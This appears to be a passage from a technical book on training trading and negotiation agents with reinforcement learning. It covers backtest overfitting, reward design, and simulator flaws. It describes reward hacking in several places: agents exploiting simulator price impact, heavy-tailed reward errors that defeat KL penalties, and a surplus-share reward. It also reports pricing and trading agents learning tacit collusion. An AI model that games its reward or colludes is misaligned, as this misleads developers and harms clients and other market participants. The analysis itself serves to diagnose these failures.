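A backtest applies a strategy to past prices to see how it would have done. Computers can run millions of them, and some worthless strategies will do well by luck. In a three-year backtest, the annual Sharpe ratio of a strategy with no skill has a standard error of about 0.58. One such strategy should average zero, but the best of many should not:

| Worthless strategies tried | Expected annual Sharpe ratio of the best |
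|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.2 |

These figures assume independent strategies with normally distributed returns. A ratio of 1.9 would be impressive if the developer had tested only one idea, but after a thousand tests, luck alone would produce a best ratio that high.

*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) corrects for this selection and for returns that aren't normally distributed. The method estimates the ratio that the best of the trials would reach by luck, then calculates how far the observed ratio exceeds it relative to the uncertainty, and expresses the result as a confidence level between 0 and 1. For example, a strategy with normally distributed returns and a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.6 over three years has a confidence level above 0.99 if it was the only one tried, but about 0.62 if it was the best of 1,000.

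The correction depends on the developer honestly counting every trial, including abandoned ones. Even then, it can't detect the crash insurer. It lowers the confidence level when returns show occasional large losses, but it estimates how often they occur from the same history, so it can't adjust for a crash if the record doesn't contain one.

Reinforcement learning makes the trials harder to count. Every update produces a new policy, and a training run may try thousands of them on the same few years of prices. Suppose a developer trains 100 agents with different settings, saves each one at ten points during training, and chooses the policy with the best Sharpe ratio on a separate validation period from the 1,000 saved. These policies are not independent, because successive policies from the same agent behave alike, so luck should add less to the best Sharpe ratio than the table suggests,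 but the validation result is still too high on average.

The problem is worse on the training data itself, because a learning algorithm adjusts each policy towards whatever happened to work, while a backtest search only samples strategies and keeps the lucky ones. If a share rose after three quiet Tuesdays in the training history, a large neural network can learn to buy after quiet Tuesdays. The negotiation simulators described earlier can generate new sellers with new reservation prices for every episode, but replaying one price history a million times adds no new information about the market.

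### Which reward trains a better trader

Researchers have recently tested how changing the reward affects trading agents. In *Risk-averse policies for natural gas futures trading using distributional reinforcement learning* (2025), the first agents, whose reward was profit and loss, did poorly. Performance improved notably once the reward included the Sharpe ratio, but the policies did not become risk-averse.

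The study suggests that the ratio helped by putting rewards on a common scale. A price move that is large in a calm month may be ordinary in a turbulent one, and dividing by recent volatility makes the two comparable for the learning algorithm. This explanation is plausible but not yet established, because the profit-trained agents were early attempts rather than part of a controlled comparison. Training three otherwise identical agents, one each on raw profit, profit divided by recent volatility and the Sharpe-based reward, would test it. For a client, the result is already a warning that including risk in the reward does not necessarily produce a cautious agent.

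*Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards* (2025) is better designed to isolate the effect of the reward. It trains the same kind of PPO agent with either the differential Sharpe ratio or a new reward, and compares both versions with a portfolio of 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds. It uses standard financial ratios for the comparison because the training scores would not be comparable. The new reward is the agent's average return over the following days minus the average return of the allocation with the best Sharpe ratio over those days.

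This formula has a flaw that may not show up in the financial ratios. The allocation with the best Sharpe ratio doesn't depend on the agent's current choice, so subtracting its return doesn't change which choice scores highest, and the agent still maximizes its own return at each step. Suppose that over the next few days shares return an average of 0.06 percent a day and bonds 0.02 percent, and the best allocation is 40 percent shares and 60 percent bonds. That allocation earns 0.036 percent a day. An agent that puts everything into shares earns 0.06 percent and gets a positive score, despite taking more risk than the allocation it is supposed to match.

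*CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026), which trains an agent that also uses market sentiment, subtracts the market's log return instead, so an agent that buys and holds scores zero. The paper shows that this reward has the same optimal policy as plain log growth, and argues that it gives a less noisy signal. However, the subtraction reduces noise only when the agent has more than about half its money in the market. It removes the noise completely for a fully invested agent, but it adds all of the market's noise for an agent that holds only cash, whose plain log growth has none. The paper also chooses its final agent by the highest Sharpe ratio on validation data, which calls for a deflated ratio.

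### What the simulator leaves out

The regret-based reward requires knowing what every possible allocation would have earned. This is reasonable for a small investor, whose orders barely affect prices, but not for a large fund. Trading simulators often assume that the agent's orders don't affect prices, and training can find the policies that profit most from this assumption.

The simplest thing to leave out of the reward is the cost of trading. Suppose a policy replaces its whole portfolio every day and gains 0.05 percent each time before costs. Over 252 trading days, it gains 12.6 percent, ignoring compounding. If each replacement costs 0.10 percent, it loses 12.6 percent instead. An agent trained without costs will tend to learn to trade this often, because even tiny gains are worth taking when trades are free. Moody and Saffell noted that an agent also needs to know its current position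 to handle costs well, since the cost of moving to a new position depends on what it already holds.

A flat fee per dollar traded still leaves out the agent's effect on the price. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling* trains five learning algorithms on Nasdaq 100 shares, with either a flat cost of 0.10 percent or the Almgren–Chriss model, in which larger trades move the price further. Suppose an agent finds trades worth 0.30 percent before costs. Under the flat fee it gains 0.20 percent at any size, so the most profitable policy trades as much as possible. If the cost is instead 0.10 percent for every 1 percent of the day's trading volume that the agent buys, its total profit is highest when it buys 1.5 percent of the volume, falls to zero at 3 percent and is negative beyond that.

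Adding price impact to the simulator can create a new exploit if the reward counts the portfolio's current market value. Suppose the agent owns a million shares at $10 each, and buying another 10,000 pushes the price up to $10.05. The portfolio gains $50,000 on paper, which raises the agent's reward. Selling would push the price back down and erase much of that gain, but if the episode ends first, the agent keeps the reward. Valuing the final portfolio at what the agent could sell it for would remove this incentive. The reward that subtracts the market's return creates the opposite incentive. An agent that has moved into cash scores higher when the price falls, so it would benefit if its own sales had pushed the price down.

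Unfilled orders cause errors that are harder to notice. Suppose a share trades at $10.00 and the agent offers to buy at $9.99. Half the time, the price drops to $9.97, someone sells to the agent, and it loses 2 cents. The other half, the price rises to $10.03 and nobody accepts the offer. A simulator that fills every order records a 4-cent gain in the second case, so the policy appears to earn an average of 1 cent per order when it would lose an average of 1 cent in the real market. The unfilled orders tend to be the ones that would have made money, because other traders are most willing to sell when the price is about to fall.

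### Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

A simulator with fixed historical prices also leaves out other learning agents. When several agents train together, each rewarded for its own profit, they may learn to stop competing. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed this with two simulated firms that repeatedly set prices for competing products. Each firm chose among 15 prices and remembered the previous round's prices. The firms' pricing programs could not communicate, unlike the vending machine agents that emailed each other to form a cartel.

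They used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for every action in every situation. After each round, the program updates one entry:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (reward + δ × best value in the next situation)

The reward is the firm's own profit. The learning rate α determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and the discount factor δ determines how much future profit counts. At first the program picks prices at random to explore, then increasingly chooses the price with the highest estimated value.

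Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions. They measured profit gain, which is 0 percent when firms earn what they would under ordinary competition and 100 percent when they earn as much as a cartel that sets prices jointly.

| Conditions | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms with 100 possible prices | 70% |
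| Two firms with large random changes in demand | 70% |
| Two firms that give little weight to the future (δ = 0.35) | 16% |

Calvano and colleagues tested whether the programs had learned to collude, since prices could also be high because the programs hadn't discovered that undercutting was profitable. They forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price too, and both returned to their old prices over about five to seven rounds. In more than 95 percent of cases, this punishment made the original cut unprofitable. The low profit gain among short-sighted programs also supports the collusion interpretation, because a threat of future punishment matters little to a firm that hardly values the future. Much of the 16 percent gain these programs still made may come from the limited choice of prices, since rounding up from the competitive price could alone produce a gain of 12 percent.

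One of the main objections is that training takes too long. In a typical set of sessions, the programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which is more than a year and a half of continuous trading at one price change a minute. Profits started to rise well before then, and firms can train programs in simulations first. But when Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, though not quite to its former level. Collusion learned in a simulation may therefore mostly disappear when the program is used against real competitors, then return faster than it first developed.

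The market in the experiment was also much simpler than a real one. When a competitor entered and left at random, the profit gain fell below 60 percent and many price cuts became profitable. All the programs used the same learning method, and Calvano and colleagues note that coordination may be harder among programs of different kinds.

### Traders that learn to hold back

Financial markets are noisier than this pricing game, and traders can't see one another's orders. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tests whether collusion can still develop. In its main simulations, two Q-learning traders observe an asset's true value. Each earns that value minus the price, multiplied by the amount it buys. Other traders place random orders, some investors respond only to price, and a market maker sets the price based on the total orders it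 receives.

Buying more raises the price, so the two informed traders would earn more in total if both bought less. Under competition, each trades one-third more than it would in a cartel. If the market maker's price responds to orders the same way in both cases, the cartel's profit is only 12.5 percent higher than the competitive profit. Dou and colleagues report profit gain on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the cartel profit. Even a gain near 1 is therefore a modest amount of money per trade, though it could add up over many trades.

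Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions per experiment and found profits above the competitive level whether the random orders were small or large. The gain was high when these orders were small, lower when they were medium-sized and high again when they were large. One process produced the high gains with small orders, and a different one produced those with large orders.

When there was little noise and many investors responded only to price, the traders learned to punish each other. They usually traded cautiously, which kept the price from moving too far towards the asset's true value. A large price move suggested that one of them had traded more aggressively, so both did the same for a while before returning to caution. This resembles the price wars in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, although each trader could see only the price, not the other's orders.

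When there was a lot of noise, the traders could no longer tell from prices who had traded aggressively, and a learning error, rather than punishment, kept them cautious. Suppose a trader buys heavily just as the random traders also buy. The price jumps, the trader loses money, and its estimate for heavy buying falls sharply. It then avoids heavy buying, so it rarely gets the experience that would correct the estimate. If the random traders sell instead, heavy buying looks better than it is, but the trader repeats it and soon corrects the estimate. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, mostly on aggressive trades because they are the most exposed to noise. Both traders end up too cautious, and each benefits from the other's caution.

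Dou and colleagues call these processes "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, which their paper rules out. Dou and colleagues instead call behaviour collusive when profits are above the competitive level and each trader could gain in the short term by breaking away at the others' expense. Brown's objection is stronger against the learning error, which Dou and colleagues acknowledge may not count as collusion in the terms Calvano and colleagues use. Whether the behaviour counts as collusion matters legally, but in the simulations higher collusive profits went with worse liquidity and less accurate prices under both processes.

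The two processes also affect the client differently. A trader that punishes aggressive competitors is effective at making its client money, so the harm falls on other investors unless the client faces legal trouble for it. If a trader is too cautious by mistake, it misses profit that a better-designed competitor could take. Calvano and colleagues expect firms to drop programs that clearly fail to maximize profit, so this mistake might not last long in a competitive market.

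Training took even longer than in the pricing experiment, from about 20 million to 50 billion rounds. At one round per second, that is between eight months and almost 1,600 years. At a thousand rounds per second, it is between six hours and about 19 months, so the strength of the objection depends on how fast the agents trade. Dou and colleagues also point out that hedge funds often train trading programs in simulated markets before using them. Learned punishment might not carry over to a real market, since trained pricing programs lost most of their coordination with new partners. Excessive caution may carry over more easily, because it doesn't depend on knowing how a particular competitor will respond. Pairing the trained traders with unfamiliar ones, as Calvano and colleagues did, would test this.

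## Thresholds, ratios and rare large payoffs in negotiation rewards

Random orders made the traders in Dou and colleagues' simulations too cautious, but a buying agent trained without any randomness can learn no caution. Suppose every seller in training accepts any offer of $60 or more for the bicycle. The buyer with the $100 limit learns to offer exactly $60 and gains $40 every time. If it later meets a seller who won't accept less than $61, it gains nothing. Such a policy is brittle, meaning its results fall sharply when conditions differ slightly from training.

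The cause is a sharp drop in the reward when the buyer offers less than the seller's minimum of $60. The buyer earns $100 minus its offer if the seller accepts and nothing if the seller refuses, so it loses $1 by offering $61 but $40 by offering $59. The minimum never changes during training, so the buyer has no reason to leave a safety margin, and an agent that always offered $61 would earn $1 less in every episode.

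### How variation smooths the cliff

A safety margin is worthwhile when sellers' limits vary. Suppose sellers' costs follow a normal distribution around $60 and the buyer can make one offer. The buyer's average gain is the difference between $100 and the offer, multiplied by the probability that the offer covers the seller's cost. The table shows the best offer for several amounts of variation, and what each offer earns if every seller's cost later rises.

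| Standard deviation of costs | Best offer | Average gain | Gain if costs rise by $1 | Gain if costs rise by $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $60.00 | $40.00 | $0 | $0 |
| $1 | $62.33 | $37.30 | $34.22 | $0.14 |
| $5 | $67.21 | $30.34 | $29.28 | $21.99 |
| $10 | $69.07 | $25.29 | $24.44 | $20.35 |

A little variation in training protects the buyer against a $1 rise but not a $5 rise. More variation protects it against both, but can make it overpay. If real sellers all accept $60, a buyer trained with a standard deviation of $5 pays $7.21 more than necessary on every purchase. The developer therefore has to match the variation in training to the real uncertainty about sellers.

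While the agent is still experimenting, some of its offers randomly fall below its usual one, so it does better to aim above the threshold. As training makes its offers more consistent, it can aim closer. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar tension in negotiations with a deadline and compared them to cliff-walking, a standard exercise in which the shortest route runs along the edge of a cliff.

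Chang trained neural networks to divide three goods with a programmed opponent in at most 20 rounds. An agreement could earn the agent up to 6 points, and reaching the deadline earned −1. When the opponent conceded at a steady rate, each round of waiting gained the agent about a twentieth of the total, but it lost all of this if it reached the deadline. An agent that only decided when to accept learned to wait longer and longer, until it reached the deadline without an agreement. Agents that also made offers finished at about round 15 against this opponent and earned roughly 84 percent of the maximum.

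Chang concluded that agents need varied offers to find the best deals but consistent offers to avoid the deadline. Agents that drew their offers from a normal distribution averaged 4.99 points over 400 games, with a range of 0.29 between the best and worst results. Agents that used a Cauchy distribution, which produces more extreme offers, averaged 5.05 points with a range of 4.40. A client might well notice the wider range, even though the averages are nearly the same.

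Shrinking the payoff each round can move the best time to settle away from the deadline. If payoffs shrink by 5 percent a round, the best time to settle with the steadily conceding opponent is still right at the deadline, between rounds 19 and 20. If they shrink by 15 percent, it is about round 6, and settling one round early or late lowers the payoff by at most 2 percent. But if the client doesn't lose value from delay in this way, the agent will settle too soon.

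### Scoring a fraction of the surplus

The reward that Liu and colleagues used to train their Qwen3 buyer has a different weakness. For a completed purchase, it is

reward = (budget − price) ÷ |budget − seller's cost|

Suppose the reward is the saving divided by the gap between budget and cost. Saving $50 when the gap is $200 then scores 0.25, half the score for saving $0.50 when the gap is $1, although the client saves a hundred times as much.

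If the buyer could see the seller's cost, this would hardly affect its behaviour, because a lower price always raises the score. But the cost is hidden, and the formula gives extra weight to sellers whose cost is close to the budget. Suppose the $100 buyer can make one offer to a seller whose cost is equally likely to be $60 or $98:

| Offer | Score if cost is $60 | Score if cost is $98 | Average score | Average gain |
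|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.500 | $20 |
| $98 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.525 | $2 |

The higher offer gets the better score and loses 90 percent of the buyer's average gain.

The effect is smaller when costs vary more smoothly. When the seller's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from $40 to $100, the buyer's average gain is highest at an offer of $70, but its average share of the surplus is highest at $77.93. The higher offer raises the deal rate from 50 to 63 percent and lowers the average gain from $15.00 to $13.95. A bonus of about $16 for every deal would shift the offer by the same amount, so a surplus-share reward can bias the buyer toward closing deals without any explicit bonus. Several rounds of haggling should weaken the effect, because the buyer can learn something about the seller's cost before committing.

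The fraction stops expensive goods from dominating training. The dataset that Liu and colleagues used includes a Christmas tree listed at $469.99 and the $70 cologne. However, switching to a reward in dollars may change very little, because GRPO compares attempts at the same purchase. The switch multiplies every reward in the group by the same gap, which leaves the advantages unchanged if GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. A developer who wants larger savings to count for more also has to omit that division, as Dr. GRPO does.

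Dividing by the gap also produces extreme scores when the gap is close to zero. A buyer with a $100 budget that pays $110 to a seller with a cost of $99.99 would score −1,000. Liu and colleagues exclude cases where the budget equals the cost, which prevents division by zero but not extreme scores. They then clip the reward to between −1 and 1.

When the seller's cost exceeds the buyer's budget, clipping the reward at −1 gives small and large losses the same score. If the budget is $50 and the cost is $60, the seller won't accept less than $60, so the buyer overspends by at least the $10 gap and any purchase scores −1 or lower before clipping. Purchases at $60, $70 and $500 would score −1, −2 and −45 without clipping, but all score −1 with it. Liu and colleagues call this a directional penalty. It ranks walking away above any loss, but it gives the buyer no reason to prefer a small loss to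 a large one.

The penalty for over-budget offers creates another cliff. With the $56 budget for the cologne, paying $56.00 scores zero and offering $56.01 scores −1. It is less dangerous than the seller's limit because the buyer can see its own budget.

### Learning from rare agreements

When the reward arrives only at the end of a negotiation, GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt ends without a deal. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the probability that all attempts in a group of eight fail is (1 − q)⁸. That is 0.4 percent when q is 0.5, 43 percent when q is 0.1 and 66 percent when q is 0.05. Liu and colleagues used 64 groups in each update, one for each purchase, so about 28 of them would contribute nothing if q were 0.1.

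Rare successes also carry little information about price. If one attempt in eight ends in a profitable deal and the rest score zero, dividing by the standard deviation gives the successful attempt an advantage of +2.65 whatever the price, so training reinforces buying a bicycle at $99 as strongly as buying it at $60. Price starts to matter only when at least two attempts in the group reach a deal.

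The buyer trained by Liu and colleagues nearly had this problem but recovered. Before training, it opened with offers near its budget. In the first 12 updates, it learned to open much lower, and its reward rose. Between updates 12 and 20, its opening offers became so low that sellers kept refusing. Negotiations grew longer, the deal rate fell to its lowest point and the reward levelled off. Between updates 20 and 30, the buyer raised its opening offers slightly and closed more deals. Between updates 30 and 60, it lowered its opening offers again while its deal rate stayed at about 90 percent.

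The reward stayed flat during the deadlock even though the policy was changing considerably. A buyer that closes 90 percent of its deals and gets half the surplus scores 0.45, and so does one that closes half its deals and gets 90 percent of the surplus. A developer who looked only at the reward would wrongly conclude that training had stalled.

Randomness probably helped the buyer recover from the deadlock. Both models generated their words partly at random, so attempts at the same purchase could end differently and training could favour the successful ones. A buyer that always made the same low offer to a seller with fixed replies might have stayed deadlocked.

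A better sequence of prices, such as the buyer's offers of $10, $25 and $30 for the cologne, may explain the later improvement, which Liu and colleagues attribute to persuasion. Having the buyer make the same offers with neutral messages would show how much the words contributed.

The buyer learned the budget rule much faster than it learned to bargain. Violations almost disappeared within the first few updates. At the untrained model's violation rate, about 58 percent of groups would contain at least one violation, so most updates could compare breaking the rule with obeying it. A mistake that occurred once in 10,000 negotiations would have appeared only about three times in the whole run, so the same penalty would have had little effect on it.

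### What the benchmark adds up

Liu and colleagues tested the buyer on 128 products that weren't used in training, with four negotiations for each. The seller was the same model as in training.

| Buyer | Reward | Deal rate | Surplus share in deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3 | 0.766 | 92.0% | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 91.8% | 0.438 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.342 | 91.2% | 0.370 |
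| Untrained Qwen3 | 0.013 | 73.4% | 0.239 |

The trained buyer beat GPT-5.4 by getting better prices, since the two closed almost the same share of deals. Roughly a fifth of its improvement over the untrained model came from avoiding negative scores. The untrained model's deal rate multiplied by its surplus share is 0.176, but its actual reward was 0.013, so negative scores must account for the difference. The benchmark weights every product equally, so it doesn't show which buyer would save a shopper the most money.

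The test provides little evidence about walking away. In training, the reward reached 0.826 in negotiations where a deal was possible. If the test had a similar mix and the other negotiations scored about zero, only about 7 percent of its negotiations were no-gains scenarios, compared with 35 percent in the simulator of Bergemann and colleagues.

In no-gains scenarios, the average reward rose during training from −0.438 towards zero, which Liu and colleagues interpret as the buyer learning to quit. The buyer may instead have learned to let the rounds run out, which also scores zero. Quitting early earns no extra reward, and these negotiations remained longer than the others. Counting exits and timeouts separately would show which the buyer had learned.

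### Choosing the highest score

A developer who saves several versions of a negotiator and keeps the highest scorer can overestimate how good it is, even if the test is accurate on average. Its score may be high partly through luck, just as the best of many worthless trading strategies looks good by chance. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In one of its examples, three options are all worth zero, and the estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated.

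The disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, because luck is less likely to determine which option ranks first. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results but kept this conclusion.

For negotiators, how much selection inflates the best score depends mainly on the number of test negotiations. Liu and colleagues' reported standard error implies that the trained buyer's reward had a standard deviation of about 0.23 per negotiation. If a developer tested ten equally good versions of such a buyer on 512 negotiations each and picked the one with the highest score, that score would be too high by about 0.016 on average. With 20 negotiations each, it would be too high by about 0.08. Both errors are too small to explain the trained buyer's lead of 0.36 over GPT-5.4.

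Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting estimates with Bayesian methods, which combine each result with what the developer expected beforehand. If the true quality of the saved versions varies about as much as the test error, the adjustment halves each score's distance from the average. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that another article took a similar approach a year after the original paper.

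### When the reward itself has rare large errors

Running more test negotiations reduces sampling error but doesn't correct errors in the reward. Suppose a simulator occasionally misreads a selling agent's price of $75 as $7,500. With a cost of $60, the agent's reward is $7,440 instead of $15. If this happens once in a thousand sales, wording that doubles the error rate raises the average reward by about $7.40, as much as raising every sale price by $7.40.

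Developers often try to prevent such exploitation by keeping the trained policy close to the original model. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which multiplies each outcome's new probability by the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and adds up the results. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL divergence

where β determines the strength of the penalty. Bergemann and colleagues used a penalty of this kind, while Liu and colleagues set theirs to zero.

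*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this protection can fail if the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The proof depends on making very large rewards slightly more common. To add at least 10 to the average, a policy can get a reward above 1,000 in 1 percent of negotiations, or above 100,000 in 0.01 percent. The table gives the KL divergence for two original policies, a heavy-tailed one where the probability of a reward above t is 1/t², and a light-tailed one where it is e⁻ᵗ.

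| Reward above | New frequency | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0013 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.000017 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the policy can get the same increase for an ever smaller penalty. In general, for any target reward and any limit on KL divergence, some policy exceeds the target within the limit, provided that:

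- the original policy's reward has a heavy tail and a finite average
- the same action in the same situation always leads to the same next situation
- the reward depends only on the final situation, such as the completed text

If the real gain has a light tail, a policy this close to the original can't improve it much, so nearly all of the extra reward comes from error.

The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence, and that this may still bring real gains. They are more worried about developers holding the divergence at a fixed value, because an agent that has found an exploit can then raise its reward by making the exploit more extreme and letting its ordinary behaviour get worse.

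### Whether negotiation rewards meet the conditions

Most of the negotiation rewards described so far don't have heavy tails. Liu and colleagues' reward stays between −1 and 1, and Bergemann and colleagues' stays between 0 and 2.5. A buyer's gain in dollars is also limited, because the price can't fall below zero, but a seller's gain has no ceiling unless the simulator enforces the buyer's limit.

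Negotiation usually breaks the second condition too, because the same message can get different replies. If a counterpart sometimes misreads prices, the agent can make the mistake more common only if some messages cause more misreadings than others. The condition would hold if the counterpart always gave the same reply to the same conversation.

A bounded reward can still be hacked, as the $98 offer shows, but keeping KL divergence from the original model small gives more protection when the reward is bounded. Suppose the reward is capped at 1, an exploit scores 1, normal behaviour scores 0.5, and the original model uses the exploit once in a thousand negotiations. To raise its average reward by 0.25, the agent must use the exploit about half the time, which takes a KL divergence of about 2.8. The cap prevents it from getting the same gain by using the exploit less often and scoring higher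 each time.

Bounding a reward can also make it less accurate. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent: if its developer clipped its profits, it would have no reason to consider the full size of huge gains or losses. Clipping each month's loss at 10 percent would raise the crash insurer's apparent average return from 0.49 to 0.89 percent. For a negotiator, clipping does the least damage when extreme values come from tiny gaps or simulator mistakes, and the most when a single deal really could ruin the client.

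Kwa and colleagues prove that real gains grow without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that the real gain is unbounded and the error is light-tailed and independent of it. The result can fail if the error depends on the real gain, even when the error's tail is light. Suppose a judge scores excellent and terrible negotiations perfectly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. Even though its errors average zero at every level of quality, the highest scores go mostly to mediocre negotiations that it overrated.

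Judges that score text don't seem to produce heavy-tailed scores in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, and most of their tests suggested light tails, although the results for one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. Using the best result 1 percent of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. A more powerful search might find worse examples, and neither model was judging negotiations.

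### Replacing the KL penalty

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on outcomes that have become many times more likely. For the heavy-tailed policy in the table above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 stays at about 4.6 in every row instead of shrinking towards zero.

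Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with GRPO on a small Qwen model that answered ordinary prompts. One reward model supplied the training scores, and a stronger one scored the results as a check. Because the training scores had light tails, the researchers raised them to powers as high as 10 to make the tails heavy. With a KL penalty, the training score generally kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With a Rényi penalty, the stronger model's score usually rose and then levelled off.

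The Rényi runs in this experiment may have been more stable partly because their penalty was stronger, and not only because it was a different kind of penalty. Both penalties had the same weight, but for the same change in policy, Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than KL divergence. Increasing the weight on the KL penalty until both kinds of run moved equally far from the original model would separate the two explanations.

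Raising rewards to a power can also change which policy scores best, even though it keeps individual outcomes in the same order. If a developer raised surplus share to the eighth power, a buyer that always captured 80 percent of the surplus would earn an average reward of 0.17. A buyer that captured 90 percent half the time and reached no deal the other half would earn 0.22, despite capturing only 45 percent of the surplus on average.

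Zhang and colleagues also prove that capping Rényi divergence limits how far the reward can rise. The proof covers many heavy-tailed distributions but not power laws such as the 1/t² tail. They prove a similar result for a simpler method, in which the developer leaves the model unchanged, generates several attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. Both results limit the gain in the written reward but don't guarantee that the client's outcome improves.

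## Dependence on the counterparts met in training

Even a bounded, accurate reward can produce a policy that does badly after deployment, because the best policy depends on the counterparts it faces. Suppose the $100 buyer can make one offer to a seller whose cost is equally likely to be anywhere from $40 to $80. An offer of p succeeds with probability (p − 40)/40, so the average gain is (100 − p)(p − 40)/40. The best offer is $70, which gains $22.50 on average. If every seller's cost then rises by $30, an offer of $70 gains nothing, while $85 would gain about $5.60.

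| Seller costs | Gain from offering $70 | Best offer | Gain from best offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 to $50 | $30.00 | $50 | $50.00 |
| $40 to $80 (training) | $22.50 | $70 | $22.50 |
| $50 to $90 | $15.00 | $75 | $15.63 |
| $60 to $100 | $7.50 | $80 | $10.00 |
| $70 to $110 | $0 | $85 | $5.63 |

The reward function is the same in every row. Because these sellers' costs vary, the gain falls gradually instead of dropping suddenly as it does with a fixed $60 minimum. Most of the fall also comes from the market. In the last row the buyer earns $22.50 less than in training, but even a buyer that adapted perfectly would earn about $16.90 less. The first row is more deceptive because the old policy earns more than it did in training, even though it could earn another $20 by adapting. A developer can only recognize this shortfall by comparing the policy with others that face the same new counterparts.

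The mix of counterparts can change without anyone intending it. Agents that train together can also develop habits that work only with each other, and a counterpart can deliberately search for a policy's weaknesses.

### A freight market with rivals

Most negotiation experiments pair one agent with one counterpart, so they can't show what happens when rivals want the same deal. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated freight market, where shippers pay carriers to move goods and nine negotiating programs play both roles. All four authors work for Freight Technologies, which develops automated freight-brokering and negotiation software, and they disclose this as a potential competing interest. Their code and logs are public.

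Every shipper bargains with every carrier at the same time, for up to 12 turns. A standard matching procedure then assigns each shipper to at most one carrier. Shippers prefer the lowest rate they have agreed on and carriers prefer the highest, so a carrier can agree on a price and still lose the job to a cheaper rival. A carrier's margin is its rate minus the route's reference price, or zero if it gets no job.

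The market ran under three conditions: 400 negotiations with all nine programs on each side, 432 with only seven carriers, and 432 with only seven shippers. In the last two conditions, the researchers left out each of the 36 possible pairs of programs in turn. They used a signed-rank test to compare each pair of programs on the days when both were present, and corrected for the 36 comparisons within each condition and role.

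Two of the programs were trained by reinforcement learning with PPO. The isolated policy (RL) bargained with one counterpart at a time and had no rivals. Its reward was a score from 0 to 1 for the closing price, or zero for no deal. The rival-trained policy (RL2) competed with one or two others and received its price score only if it won the match. It was penalized 0.5 for failing to agree and 0.15 for agreeing but losing the job.

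The carriers' results are below. Each cell gives the match rate and the average margin.

| Carrier program | Balanced | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules (R) | 93% / −$46 | 93% / −$19 | 94% / −$62 |
| Rules with a value estimate (RV) | 92% / −$22 | 93% / $0 | 89% / −$40 |
| Search over guessed limits (IS) | 69% / $71 | 82% / $115 | 23% / $31 |
| Optimizer (OPT) | 79% / $80 | 87% / $79 | 76% / $75 |
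| Optimizer that tracks offers (OPT2) | 80% / $84 | 91% / $114 | 69% / $64 |
| Imitation of OPT2 (ML) | 89% / $46 | 94% / $61 | 86% / $60 |
| Imitation with learned acceptance (ML2) | 79% / $99 | 84% / $112 | 62% / $65 |
| Isolated policy (RL) | 62% / $90 | 84% / $142 | 16% / $41 |
| Rival-trained policy (RL2) | 92% / $29 | 93% / $36 | 92% / $36 |

In the balanced market, the isolated policy statistically tied for first place with ML2 and the two optimizers. It beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce, but its match rate fell from 62 to 16 percent when shippers were scarce. With seven shippers and nine carriers, at least two carriers must go without a job, and the isolated policy and the search program were usually among them. The isolated policy had learned to hold out for a good price, but in training it had never lost a deal it had already agreed to.

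The rival-trained policy kept a match rate of at least 92 percent as a carrier in every condition, but this is weak evidence that training against rivals helps, because the two rule-based programs had no training and were about as stable. All three also charged the least, which probably explains their match rates, since shippers choose the lowest price. The fixed-rules program won a job in more than nine out of ten negotiations but lost money on average, so a high match rate can be as misleading as a high deal rate.

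The collapse in matches also didn't reduce the isolated policy's average earnings below those of the rival-trained policy. When shippers were scarce, the isolated policy averaged $40.80 per negotiation and the rival-trained policy $36.40, with confidence intervals that largely overlap. The isolated policy got fewer jobs but earned about $255 on each, compared with about $40 for the rival-trained policy. A client who needs steady work might still prefer the rival-trained policy.

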